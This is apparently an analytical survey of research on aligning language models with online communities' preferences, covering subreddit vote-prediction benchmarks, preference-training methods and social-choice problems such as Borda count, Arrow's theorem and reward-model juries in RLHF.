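*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 language models on four tasks, using 12,149 items from 6,919 subreddits. Each item has a post and, on average, four comments that differ in popularity and emotional tone. Models usually also get a profile of the community, which GPT-4o wrote from the community's most upvoted posts and comments.

| Task | Best result | Model |
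|---|---|---|
| Pick the comment the community prefers | 40% correct | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Predict how its preference divides among the comments | Rank correlation of 0.17 (1 is a perfect match) | Grok-4 |
| Write a reply in the community's style | Highest rating from three AI judges | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Work out which community produced a given pattern of preference | 84% correct | GPT-4o |

To mark the answers, Lin and Wei needed to know what each community preferred, and Reddit makes this difficult because it publishes only a comment's net score, the upvotes minus the downvotes. They therefore estimate the number of upvotes $U$ and downvotes $D$, and from these the share of voters who approve:

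$$\hat{r} = \frac{\alpha_0 + U}{\alpha_0 + \beta_0 + U + D}$$

The terms $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ act as a few imaginary upvotes and downvotes added to each comment's real ones, in the same proportion as the votes on the post. They keep a comment with only two real votes from getting an extreme estimate. If $\alpha_0$ is 8 and $\beta_0$ is 2, a comment with 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes gets 18/25, or 0.72, while one with 100 upvotes and 95 downvotes gets 108/205, or 0.53. Both have a net score of 5, but two-thirds of the votes on the first comment are upvotes, compared with about half on the second.

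The formula makes a sensible distinction, but it requires vote counts that Reddit hides. Lin and Wei infer them from the comment's net score and the post's share of upvotes, but don't explain how. The post's share is the same for every comment under it, so these inputs can't distinguish between two of its comments that both have a net score of 5.

The last step, dividing the community's preference among the comments, causes more trouble. Lin and Wei compare expected upvotes, $\alpha_0 + U$, rather than approval shares. In the example, the comment that most voters liked has 18 expected upvotes and would get 14% of the community's preference, while the one that nearly half of them disliked has 108 and would get 86%. A model that correctly judged which comment had broader approval would be penalized.

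### How well do models predict the votes?

Guessing among about four options would give roughly 25% accuracy, so 40% is better than chance, but not by much. Accuracy was lower for subreddits with few subscribers, which Lin and Wei link to having less data about them. A general model is also least likely to know the customs of these communities. But some of the drop may come from the labels, which are noisier when few people vote.

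The 84% accuracy in recognising a community is weaker evidence that models infer its values than it seems, because much of that accuracy remains when the pattern of preference is removed and only the text is left. GPT-4o then keeps 92% of its accuracy and DeepSeek-V3 keeps 94%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4-32B rely more on the preferences and keep 75% and 70%. A model can identify a baking community from a question about sourdough without any information about what bakers value.

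DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, identified the community's top comment less than 10% of the time in the second task, far less often than guessing would. Lin and Wei suspect that deep reasoning is poorly suited to rigid classification. They also limited every answer to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), so R1 may have reached the limit before it finished answering.

Two studies with newer models use their own data, so they can't show how much the 40% figure has changed. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) collected 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits. Half had scores in the top 5% for their subreddit and half were in the bottom 70%, and models had to predict which group each comment was in. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random high-scoring comment above a random low-scoring one, so guessing gives 0.5. GPT-5-mini got between 0.53 and 0.57,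 depending on the prompt. The best prompted model, GPT-4o, reached 0.62 when its prompt also included a description of the subreddit and the comment being answered. ModernBERT, a much smaller model trained on each subreddit's votes, reached 0.74.

With plain prompts, the language models missed over 80% of the comments that communities had voted up. Goyal and colleagues examined a sample of GPT-4o's errors and found that it marked down short jokes, inside references and swearing, apparently because it was applying a general idea of quality. That explanation is plausible, but the prompt probably contributed. It asked whether a comment was in the top 5%, so a model that took it literally would say yes about 5% of the time, while the correct answer was yes half the time. Training on the votes corrects how often the model says yes, as well as teaching it the community's taste.

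A separate ModernBERT for each subreddit performed only slightly better than one trained on all 15 together (0.74 against 0.73). Most of what predicted a high score may therefore be common to all the subreddits. But the pooled model had 15 times as much data and could often have identified the subreddit from the topic, so the small gap doesn't prove that the communities value the same things.

*Handle with CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 2020 news articles about the coronavirus. The models had to react to each article as a member of one of 207 subreddits might, and the paper compared their reactions with up to five of the most upvoted real comments. Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated how positive or negative each community was on average much more accurately when it was given the subreddit's name. On single articles, it matched the community's attitude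 63% of the time with the name and 59% without. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better with the name than without it.

There was little room for improvement here, although Wen and colleagues call the result a collapse. Copying the attitude of the community's top comment would have scored only 68%. The results for the tone of the reaction, a finer measure, are more worrying. Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro a subreddit's name made it more accurate for 95 subreddits and less accurate for 75. A model can correctly predict that a community is usually gloomy and still fail to predict which news will cheer it up.

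### Putting the community's name into training

A prompt can only draw on what a model already knows about a subreddit. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *ComPO*, instead trained a model on the votes of 187 subreddits that discuss science, finance, history, politics or gender. Their 1.37 million training examples each consist of a question, the subreddit's name and two answers. The preferred answer was posted later than the other but had at least twice as many upvotes. Requiring it to be the later one is a useful precaution, since early comments have more time to collect votes.

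They used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a question $x$ in community $c$, with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, the penalty is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y^+ \mid c, x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid c, x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y^- \mid c, x)}{p_0(y^- \mid c, x)}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer, $p_0$ is the probability it gave before this stage, $\beta$ is a fixed scale, and $\sigma$ turns a gap into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The penalty falls as the ratio $p/p_0$ for the preferred answer grows relative to the same ratio for the rejected one. Only $c$ is new, and the researchers add it by typing the subreddit's name before the question. It identifies the chooser, which ordinary RLHF leaves out, although the chooser is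 now a whole subreddit.

Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4 judge which of two answers would get more upvotes in the subreddit. Answers from a model trained with subreddit names beat those from a model trained without them in 55% of comparisons on gender and 62% on history, with the other fields in between. When the researchers gave the first model the name of a random subreddit from the same field, its answers won only 41% to 48% of comparisons against those it wrote with the right name, so it had learned something about particular communities.

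Human judges also favoured the model trained with subreddit names, by 46.5% to 37.1%, with the rest ties. The gap was largest for r/Conservative, at 51% to 28%. But only 13% of the judges used the subreddit daily, and those who didn't belong to it prepared by browsing it for five to ten minutes. Like GPT-4, they were guessing how the community would vote. Only one of these results, from a separate experiment, relied on real votes instead of impressions of the community. In that experiment, adding the subreddit's name to a reward model gave a small improvement in its predictions, of at most 1.2 percentage points.

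### Treating what is usual as what is preferred

Some communities have no votes that separate good answers from bad ones, and asking their members to label examples could upset them. Gerard and Volkova had eating disorder support groups in mind when they developed a method that needs only the replies a community has accepted. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) describes how it works:

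1. A fixed encoder turns past posts and accepted replies into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
2. For a new post, the program finds the most similar past posts (150 in the main tests) and collects the replies that the community accepted there.
3. It gives each candidate reply a density, which is high if many accepted replies lie close to it.
4. It treats the denser of two candidates as the preferred one and trains a language model on these pairs with DPO.

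If $x$ is a candidate and $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the accepted replies, the density is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp\left(-\frac{d(x, x_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $d$ is distance and $\sigma$, here a width that the program sets from the data, controls how quickly the influence of a reply fades. Suppose the forum has accepted two comments on similar stories and $\sigma$ is 1. A blunt draft lies at distances 0.5 and 1 from them, and a gentle draft at 1.5 and 2. The blunt draft's density is the average of 0.88 and 0.61, or about 0.74, and the gentle draft's is about 0.23. The program records blunt as the forum's preference.

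Gerard and Volkova first checked the density scores against known votes in seven subreddits. Voters preferred the denser reply in 57% of pairs on r/askculinary and 72% on r/askhistorians, with the other subreddits in between. A model trained on labelled preferences picked the preferred reply in 65% to 80% of pairs. Density predicted votes better where voters agreed more strongly. But the pool of past replies in this test included both winners and losers of these votes. The test therefore shows that people tend to upvote replies that resemble what others write in similar threads, but not that acceptance adds anything to frequency.

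They then applied the method to eating disorder communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and to Russian-language groups on the network VKontakte that document a conflict. They measured acceptance by upvotes, replies, likes, reposts or whether the thread continued. Three AI judges compared the outputs for relevance and authenticity (how well they fitted the community's usual tone). The judges preferred the new method to the untrained model in 72% to 81% of comparisons, and to a model trained only to imitate the community's text in 54% to 58% (for the Reddit community, the paper's table gives 54% and its text 59%). On 200 examples, the AI judges agreed with the majority of three human experts 78% of the time.

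Most of the improvement therefore comes simply from training on the community's writing, and density adds a little. The criteria are also narrow for such a sensitive setting, because a reply can sound exactly like a member of an eating disorder forum and still harm its reader. Replies to a post also don't always show acceptance, since a frightening post may get dozens from alarmed members.

The method can also rank candidates when all of them are poor. In one thread about the safety of semaglutide, a drug used for weight loss, both machine-written candidates missed the point, and the program ranked a definition of the keto diet higher. Gerard and Volkova present this as a failure that occurs when every candidate is far from anything the community has accepted.

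### Accepted, upvoted or endorsed?

Members of a community can accept a practice without endorsing it. In the earlier forum example, all 100 members write bluntly but would prefer the custom to be gentle. A density score based on the forum's archive would still be higher for blunt posts, and votes would favour them too if members upvote whatever fits the current custom.

Gerard and Volkova anticipate this, saying that acceptance describes how a community behaves and should not count as endorsement or consent. They recommend the method for stable communities whose values fit the system's purpose, not for whole platforms. This is a fair account of what the data can support. But the training step still labels the denser reply "preferred", so the distinction between acceptance and endorsement is lost in the finished model.

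Votes are closer to judgements than posts are, but it is often unclear what a vote is judging. A member may upvote a comment because it is true, because it made her laugh, or because the writer was kind to her last week. None of these reasons is a view about how members should comment. Vote totals also give more weight to people who vote often. In the divided forum, suppose the 60 members who like bluntness each vote on one comment in 20, while the 40 who like gentleness each vote on one in four. An average comment then gets three votes from the first group and ten from the second, so the minority decides most scores.

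People who have left don't vote, so if the 40 gentle members give up on the forum, the scores will soon make it look as if everyone there loves bluntness. Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that their data leaves out departed members and silent readers, even though a trained system may affect these people too. Kumar and colleagues admit that they treat each subreddit as having one set of preferences, because Reddit doesn't reveal who cast which vote. They warn that their approach could strengthen echo chambers and shut out members who disagree, and they suggest combining it with methods that present several views.

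Moderators and ranking systems affect the data before anyone votes. Members can't upvote a comment that a moderator has deleted, and they rarely see one at the bottom of a long page. Goyal and colleagues list visibility, timing and bandwagon effects among the weaknesses of their labels. Kumar and colleagues' rule about later answers deals with timing, but a late comment that gets a few quick upvotes can still rise on the page and collect more. Small groups can vote together to trigger this effect, which Gerard and Volkova recognise as a way to poison the training data.

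If a community rewards cruelty or false medical claims, models trained with any of these methods will learn to produce them. Gerard and Volkova say that any correction must come from outside the acceptance data, through filtering or later safety measures. Someone must then decide which of the community's norms are harmful, which can't be determined from the votes.

Some evidence suggests that votes track what people say they value. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024), by a team that overlaps with the one behind VASTU, used a language model to identify values in popular content from 80 subreddits. It found 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022, and reports that they closely match lists earlier researchers built from surveys. This makes it unlikely that votes are only noise. But a match between lists is little evidence of how a given community applies those values, and a language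 model asked to name values may well name familiar ones.

### What rules and removals would add

Lin and Wei suggest that moderation logs and data on whether comments follow explicit rules could improve on votes. Both would help developers distinguish between comments that scored low because they were dull, late, unpopular or forbidden. If a moderator removed a comment and cited a rule against insults, the developer learns that it broke a norm, or at least that the moderator thought so.

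Written rules also state directly how members ought to act. Kumar and colleagues note that r/AskHistorians expects detailed academic answers with sources, while r/History covers similar questions without enforcing this standard. A developer could learn this difference from the rules in a minute, but a model would need many votes to learn it. However, most of the subreddits in their data had no description of their norms, and the existing descriptions left out a good deal. In VASTU, adding a subreddit's description raised GPT-4o's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.61, and helped the other models even less.

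| Record | What it can reveal | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that remain | What is usual | Whether members would choose it |
| Votes | What active voters liked among the comments they saw | Why they liked it, and what others thought |
| Removals with reasons | Where moderators draw the line | Whether members agree with them |
| Written rules | What the community officially expects | Whether anyone follows or still supports the rule |

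The records are most useful when they conflict. Suppose the forum has a rule against harsh criticism of first drafts, but moderators remove only one harsh comment in ten, and the other nine get plenty of upvotes. The rule may be out of date, the moderators may be overworked, or a few enthusiastic voters may be outweighing the newcomers. The developer can't tell which from the archive, but the conflict gives him a better question to ask the members, including those who never vote.

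## How should differing answers be combined?

Earlier, all 100 members picked blunt drafts although they wanted a gentle forum. The developer avoids this problem by asking about the whole forum, but the members may still disagree. Suppose he offers them three practices in private: blunt comments, gentle comments, and mixed comments that praise something in the story and then plainly name its main fault.

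| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Blunt | Mixed | Gentle |
| 45 | Mixed | Gentle | Blunt |

Blunt wins a vote against either alternative by 55 to 45, but an ordinary reward model trained on the same members' choices would give mixed the highest score.

### What pooled training does with disagreement

The reward model's order matches that of the *Borda count*, a voting rule. With three options, the rule gives 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and none for a third. Mixed wins with 55 × 1 + 45 × 2, or 145 points, against 110 for blunt and 45 for gentle, because nobody ranks it last.

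Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that reward models trained on pooled comparisons rank options by Borda count. They were interested in *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as who she is or how she read the instructions. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of choosers who pick $a$ over $b$, they define the Borda count of $a$ as its average share against all the options in the set $A$:

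$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b)$$

An option gets a share of one half against itself. Mixed therefore scores (0.5 + 0.45 + 1)/3 = 0.65, blunt scores 0.53, and gentle scores 0.32. This is the same order as before.

The proof depends on a property of the best-fitting scores. When training can't improve the fit any further, the shares that the model predicts for an option, added up over all its rivals, equal the shares that people actually gave it. An option that collects more votes in total must therefore have a higher score. In the forum, mixed collects 0.45 + 1, or 1.45, blunt collects 1.10 and gentle collects 0.45. The scores that reproduce these totals are about 0.53 for mixed, 0 for blunt and −0.99 for gentle. They get the totals right but every single pair wrong:

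| Comparison | Members' choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed over blunt | 45% | 63% |
| Blunt over gentle | 55% | 73% |
| Mixed over gentle | 100% | 82% |

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, drawn evenly from all possible pairs, and a model that can give any option any score. It also needs a small penalty on large scores when the best-fitting scores would otherwise be infinite, as when everyone picks the same one of two options. Real datasets don't cover pairs evenly, since labelers usually compare whatever answers a particular model produced. Uneven coverage can change the winner even if everyone's answers stay the same. If the developer shows members the pair of blunt and mixed five times as often as each of the other pairs, blunt gets the top score.

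Members can also change the result by misreporting their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count gives them an incentive to do so. If 36 of the 55 members who prefer blunt answers pretend to like mixed least, mixed falls to 109 points and blunt wins with 110. They would do this by picking gentle whenever the developer shows them gentle and mixed.

Borda count also gives little weight to how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled choices would make the assistant mention the grant less often, which would slightly please the majority but seriously harm the students who need the money.

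More comparisons wouldn't fix this. Suppose half the forum's members would gain 3 from a change and the other half would lose 1, for an average gain of 1. If half would instead gain 1 and the other half would lose 3, the average would be a loss of 1. Half the members would choose the change in either case, so the data would be identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar example to prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. When hidden context affects every option in the same way, comparisons can reveal how the options rank by average benefit, though not the size of the benefits. But that condition doesn't fit the forum, where disagreement is mostly about bluntness. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could let a few people with extreme views decide the outcome.

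A developer can at least find out where people disagree. *Distributional preference learning* trains a model to give each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on data in which half the labels reflected helpfulness and half harmlessness, with nothing to mark which was which. On jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. The better of two distributional models did so 13.4% of the time when the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower than the ordinary model's.

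Judging by the bottom of the range makes sense when people disagree about danger. On the forum, it would penalize any comment that some members strongly dislike, even for petty reasons.

The developer could also keep the pooled comparisons and apply a different rule to them. Copeland's rule picks the option that wins the most majority contests. It requires only the share for each pair, and blunt would win under it. But pooled comparisons can't show which option most people rank first. If one member ranks blunt, mixed, gentle and another ranks them in reverse, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if one member ranks mixed, blunt, gentle and the other ranks them in reverse, although one first choice has changed from blunt to mixed.

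### Counting communities before people

So far every member has counted once, in a single pool. A developer who thinks of the forum as a set of communities might first count votes within each community. Suppose the forum has three sections, which must choose between blunt and mixed comments for the whole forum. The poetry and short-story sections have 40 members each, and both favour blunt by 21 to 19. The 20 members of the novel section all want mixed.

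Blunt wins two of the three sections, even though 58 of the 100 members voted for mixed. The weight given to the small section isn't the cause of this mismatch.

| What each section reports | Sections count equally | Sections count by size |
|---|---|---|
| Its winner only | Blunt, 2 to 1 | Blunt, 80 to 20 |
| Its members' shares | Mixed, 65% to 35% | Mixed, 58% to 42% |

If each section reports only its winner, the count omits the 19 dissenting members in each of the large sections. Weighting by size then makes things worse, because it counts those 38 dissenters towards the side they voted against. A developer who summarises each community by its majority view before combining communities will make this mistake whatever the weights.

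The weights do matter in closer cases. If the two large sections each favour blunt by 26 to 14, blunt wins with 52 of the members' votes when sections are weighted by size. When sections are weighted equally, mixed wins with an average of about 57%.

Weighting sections by size gives every member the same influence, which is the natural choice if only individuals have claims. But a small section can then be overruled every time, and if it comments differently from everyone else, it may lose that practice altogether. Weighting sections equally gives a novelist twice the influence of a poet. An individualist could still accept this if the novelists have more at stake, though the developer would need evidence that they do.

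Giving each section equal weight also gives people a reason to dispute how the sections are divided. The poets could double their influence by splitting into two sections, without recruiting anyone. People who belong to several sections would also be counted several times, while anyone outside the sections would be left out.

The group-aware consensus score, described earlier, also counts groups equally, since it multiplies their levels of agreement regardless of their size. It would give "blunt" a score of 0 across the forum's sections because no novelist wants it. A section of any size can therefore veto an option if all its members reject it.

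### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Perhaps a cleverer rule could avoid all these difficulties. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that there are limits to this. He considered rules that take each person's ranking of at least three options and produce a ranking for a group of two or more people. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
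- It produces a complete ranking with no cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Borda count fails the fourth condition. Mixed wins when gentle is on the list, but if the developer removes gentle, blunt beats mixed by 55 to 45. Including gentle therefore changes which of the other two comes first, even though everyone on the forum prefers mixed to gentle. The theorem matters for RLHF because a reward model that follows Borda count has the same weakness. Its numerical scores can't form a cycle, but its ranking can still depend on which answers the developer includes.

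Majority voting on each pair has the opposite problem. Suppose that, from best to worst, 34 members rank blunt, mixed, gentle; 33 rank mixed, gentle, blunt; and 33 rank gentle, blunt, mixed. Then 67 members prefer blunt to mixed, 67 prefer mixed to gentle, and 66 prefer gentle to blunt. Whichever practice the forum adopts, there is another that about two-thirds of its members prefer.

Arrow's theorem leaves room for useful ways to combine preferences, and for some rules to be better than others. With only two options, as in the example of the three sections, majority voting meets all the conditions. It also works if members place the practices on a line from gentle to blunt and like each one less the further it is from their favourite, because cycles then can't arise. The 33 members who put gentle first and mixed last break this pattern. Because the theorem applies to rankings, a developer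 can also avoid it by measuring how much each option matters to people. This requires comparing one member's strength of feeling with another's, which few researchers would claim to do well.

Counting communities instead of people is no escape. If each section submits one ranking, the theorem applies to the sections.

### Voting on reasons and voting on verdicts

Members can disagree about reasons as well as options. Suppose the forum requires moderators to remove a comment if it is harsh and the story is a first draft. Three moderators consider a comment on a heavily rewritten opening chapter.

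| | Is the comment harsh? | Is this a first draft? | Remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moderator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Moderator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each moderator is consistent, but as a group they hold that the comment meets both conditions for removal and yet should stay. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit called this the *discursive dilemma*. In 2002 they proved that no rule, including majority voting, can at once accept every consistent set of individual judgements, treat people alike, treat all propositions alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of judgements for the group.

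The moderators can vote on each of the two conditions and then apply the rule, in which case the comment is removed, or they can vote only on the verdict, in which case it stays. Voting on the conditions gives the forum reasons that it can apply to the next case, but it removes a comment that two of the three moderators wanted to keep. It also gives Moderator 2 an incentive to deny that the comment is harsh.

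An AI developer faces the same choice when deciding what to ask people. For a public constitution, the developer asks people to vote on principles, which the model then uses to judge particular answers. In RLHF, people judge the answers themselves, without giving reasons. The two methods could train assistants that behave differently even if the same people took part in both, answered honestly and didn't change their minds, and both methods recorded their views accurately.

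### Choosing several statements instead of one

A group doesn't always need a single answer. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz et al., 2023) describes a way to represent a population by a short list of statements, each setting out a whole position. A language model writes the statements, so the list can include positions that no participant proposed.

Their standard is *balanced justified representation*. With $n$ people and $k$ statements, one must be able to assign people to the statements in groups of equal size (give or take one person). Let $u_i(\alpha)$ be how well statement $\alpha$ captures the view of person $i$, and $\omega(i)$ the statement assigned to her. The list fails if there is a coalition $S$ of at least $n/k$ people, a statement $\alpha$ and a level $\theta$ such that

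$$u_i(\alpha) \geq \theta \quad \text{and} \quad u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta \quad \text{for everyone in } S$$

If a group is large enough to deserve a statement, and one statement would serve all its members at some level, then at least one member must be assigned a statement that serves them at that level or better. If the forum chooses two statements for the 55 and the 45, each should represent 50 people. One can describe the blunt practice and the other the mixed one, with five of the people who prefer the blunt practice assigned to the mixed statement. The guarantee depends on the size of the group and the length of the list. The 20 novelists would deserve a statement on a list of five, but not on a list of four, where a group needs 25 people.

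To build the list, Fish and colleagues use this procedure:

1. The model looks for a statement that $n/k$ people would all rate as highly as possible, judging by the least satisfied of them.
2. The program adds the statement to the list and sets aside the $n/k$ people who like it best.
3. It repeats the search among the remaining people until the list is full.

Fish and colleagues proved that this method satisfies the standard if the model writes the best possible statement each time and predicts everyone's ratings perfectly. They also require each person to have one statement that represents her well, instead of adding up her partial agreement with all the statements. They found that adding up partial agreement would favour vague, inoffensive statements, a weakness that consensus scores share.

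In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy. A sample of 100 US residents wrote about their views, and GPT-4o helped turn the answers into five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice, one was pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported it in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Eighty-four of the 100 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

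Much of this success doesn't depend on the procedure. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked for five statements, the same 100 people rated that list almost as highly, with 78 in the top two categories. A better sign of the procedure's value is how close each list came to failing the standard, which would take a coalition of 20 people. Using the other list's statements as alternatives, Fish and colleagues could find a coalition of five people against their own list and one of nine against the simple list. They could check only those alternatives, so they don't claim to have shown that their list meets the standard. GPT-4o's predictions were also less accurate than the proof assumes. They were off by an average of 0.93 on a seven-point scale, although they put 86.7% of pairs with different ratings in the right order.

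*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this the only method so far with provable guarantees of representation. A follow-up paper, also called *Generative Social Choice* (2025), mentions another list of five statements, on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. Such a list is useful to anyone who has to understand a divided population, but the forum's developer can't use it to determine how the shared assistant should write comments.

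### A jury of reward models

An assistant does have to produce one answer at a time. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes holding an explicit vote over each answer, with reward models as the voters. The developer first learns a small set of basic scoring functions from many people's comparisons. Each person $n$ then needs only a short list of weights:

$$R_n(a) = w_{n1}v_1(a) + w_{n2}v_2(a) + \dots + w_{nK}v_K(a)$$

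On the forum, $v_1$ might measure frankness and $v_2$ warmth, and members would differ in how they weigh them. When somebody asks the assistant for a comment, a language model drafts several. A jury of these personal reward models ranks the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner. Unlike ordinary RLHF, this leaves a record of each juror's vote, and the developer can change the voting rule without retraining anything.

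Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. She set their weights by hand on six moral dimensions, such as equality, loyalty and respect for authority. Juries of 30 used four voting rules to choose among answers to three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Two of the rules were Borda count and Copeland's rule. The others were *plurality*, which counts only first choices, and *instant-runoff voting*, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers those votes to each voter's next choice. Freedman prefers instant runoff because language models tend to write several near-copies of an answer, and near-copies don't change its result.

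The four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but in only one of three when the jury mixed the centuries equally. On gender equality and marriage, plurality and instant runoff most often chose the sixteenth-century jury's favourite answer, while Borda count and Copeland's rule most often chose the twentieth-century jury's favourite.

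The likely reason is that the sixteenth-century jurors agreed with each other. Their rankings on those two questions had an average correlation of about 0.74, compared with less than 0.1 for the twentieth-century jurors, who split evenly into liberals and traditionalists. A third of the jury can win on first choices if it votes together and the rest don't. A close-knit community would have the same advantage on a real jury.

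These results only illustrate the method. The centuries disagree because Freedman gave them different weights, and three questions are too few to show how often the voting rule matters. Which 30 people served on a jury could also affect the answer as much as how the developer counted their votes. On marriage, the mixed jury's most frequent winner under instant runoff won in only 41% of 200 random juries.

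The method is adaptive because the basic scoring functions stay fixed while new people join the jury. The developer asks them a small number of questions, fits their weights and retires the oldest jurors. Freedman proves a limit on how far the jury's values can drift from the population's. One part of it comes from errors in the fitted weights, another from the jury's limited size, and a third from out-of-date jurors. If values shift by at most $\delta$ per period and jurors serve for $\omega$ periods, the third part is at most

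$$\frac{(\omega - 1)\,\delta}{2}$$

With a shift of 0.02 a year and five years of service, that is 0.04. Longer service makes the jury larger but also more out of date. The proof assumes that the original scoring functions can still describe what people care about, which might not hold if the forum came to value something nobody had thought of when it began.

### Looking for groups in people's choices

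In Freedman's experiment the groups were known in advance. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) try to find such groups in the data. They argue that a society is better described by several value systems than by one average. In their model everyone agrees on what each value means, but groups weight the values differently.

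The researchers used a Swiss survey in which 388 rail travellers each made nine choices between two train routes. They assumed that three values mattered: saving time, saving money, and comfort, which meant fewer changes and less time between trains. Their program assigns each traveller to the group whose weights on these values best predict her choices, adjusts each group's weights to fit its members, and repeats. An outer search tries altered groupings in case the program has settled on a poor one.

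With everyone in one group, the model put almost all the weight on comfort and matched 80.7% of an average traveller's choices. With three groups, it matched 84.5%.

| Group | Average size | Main weight | Who was over-represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.92 on comfort | Hardly anyone |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 on time | Business travellers (23%, against 9% overall) |
| Cost | 38 | 0.89 on cost | Shoppers (16%, against 8% overall) |

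The groups make sense even though the program never used the purpose of the trip, which is reassuring. But the survey recorded only one purpose per traveller. The same woman might pay for speed on the way to a meeting and look for a cheap ticket for a shopping trip. If so, the program has grouped travellers by situation rather than by lasting differences in values. Even if the differences do last, business travellers who have never met aren't a community.

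The number of groups is partly a matter of judgement. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measured how well each set of groups balanced accuracy against distinctness. Two groups did best, but they preferred three because two groups were barely more accurate than one.

An ordinary reward model that ignored the three values and treated all 388 travellers as one person matched 96.4% of the choices. It may have partly memorised them, but its accuracy suggests that much of the apparent disagreement came from forcing the choices into three simple values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept lower accuracy to get weights that people can read. That might be worthwhile on the forum, since members could look at their group's weights and say if they were wrong.

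### How the choice of raters changes a trained model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot on one group's answers to see whether it behaved differently, which none of the studies above did. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender, scoring each response on five qualities, such as toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. People who rated the same response differed about 85% of the time.

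The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train seven language models on different groups' ratings, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared. GPT-4o-mini evaluated the results. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was about the same size. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by about 3.5 points.

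So the choice of raters had a real but small effect. It is less clear that any group got the model it wanted. Conservative and Black participants had given the original answers higher marks for emotional awareness than liberal and White participants did, and their standard for it may differ from GPT-4o-mini's. A fair test would have members of each group judge the model trained on their group's ratings. Agreement within each group was also low. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ratings was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

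How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than whose ratings they used.

| Training data | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. The amount of data explains some of the pattern. People disagreed about 85% of the answers, so the last method discarded most of them, while keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many ratings as keeping one per answer. But averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it also leaves one per answer, so its advantage over using one person's rating can't be due to the number of answers. If one of three raters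 finds an answer very toxic, that rating affects the average but not the majority rating. Similarly, a section of the forum that reports only a winner leaves out its 19 dissenters.

Lower toxicity doesn't necessarily mean better representation, though, because a model trained on every rating still behaves the same way for everyone, including the participants who saw nothing wrong with the original answers. Ali and colleagues argue that inclusive methods improve safety instead of competing with it. Their results support this for people who noticed harm that others missed, but the same training moved the model further from what participants wanted if they thought the others were oversensitive.

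## What do pluralistic alignment methods do with values that depend on social context?

A model can answer different people differently. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways one model can represent differing values, and later work on pluralistic alignment often uses its terms.

### One request, three kinds of model

An *Overton-pluralistic* model responds to a question $x$ with the whole set of reasonable answers, $W(x)$. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public accepts at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Developers may also exclude answers for reasons such as safety.

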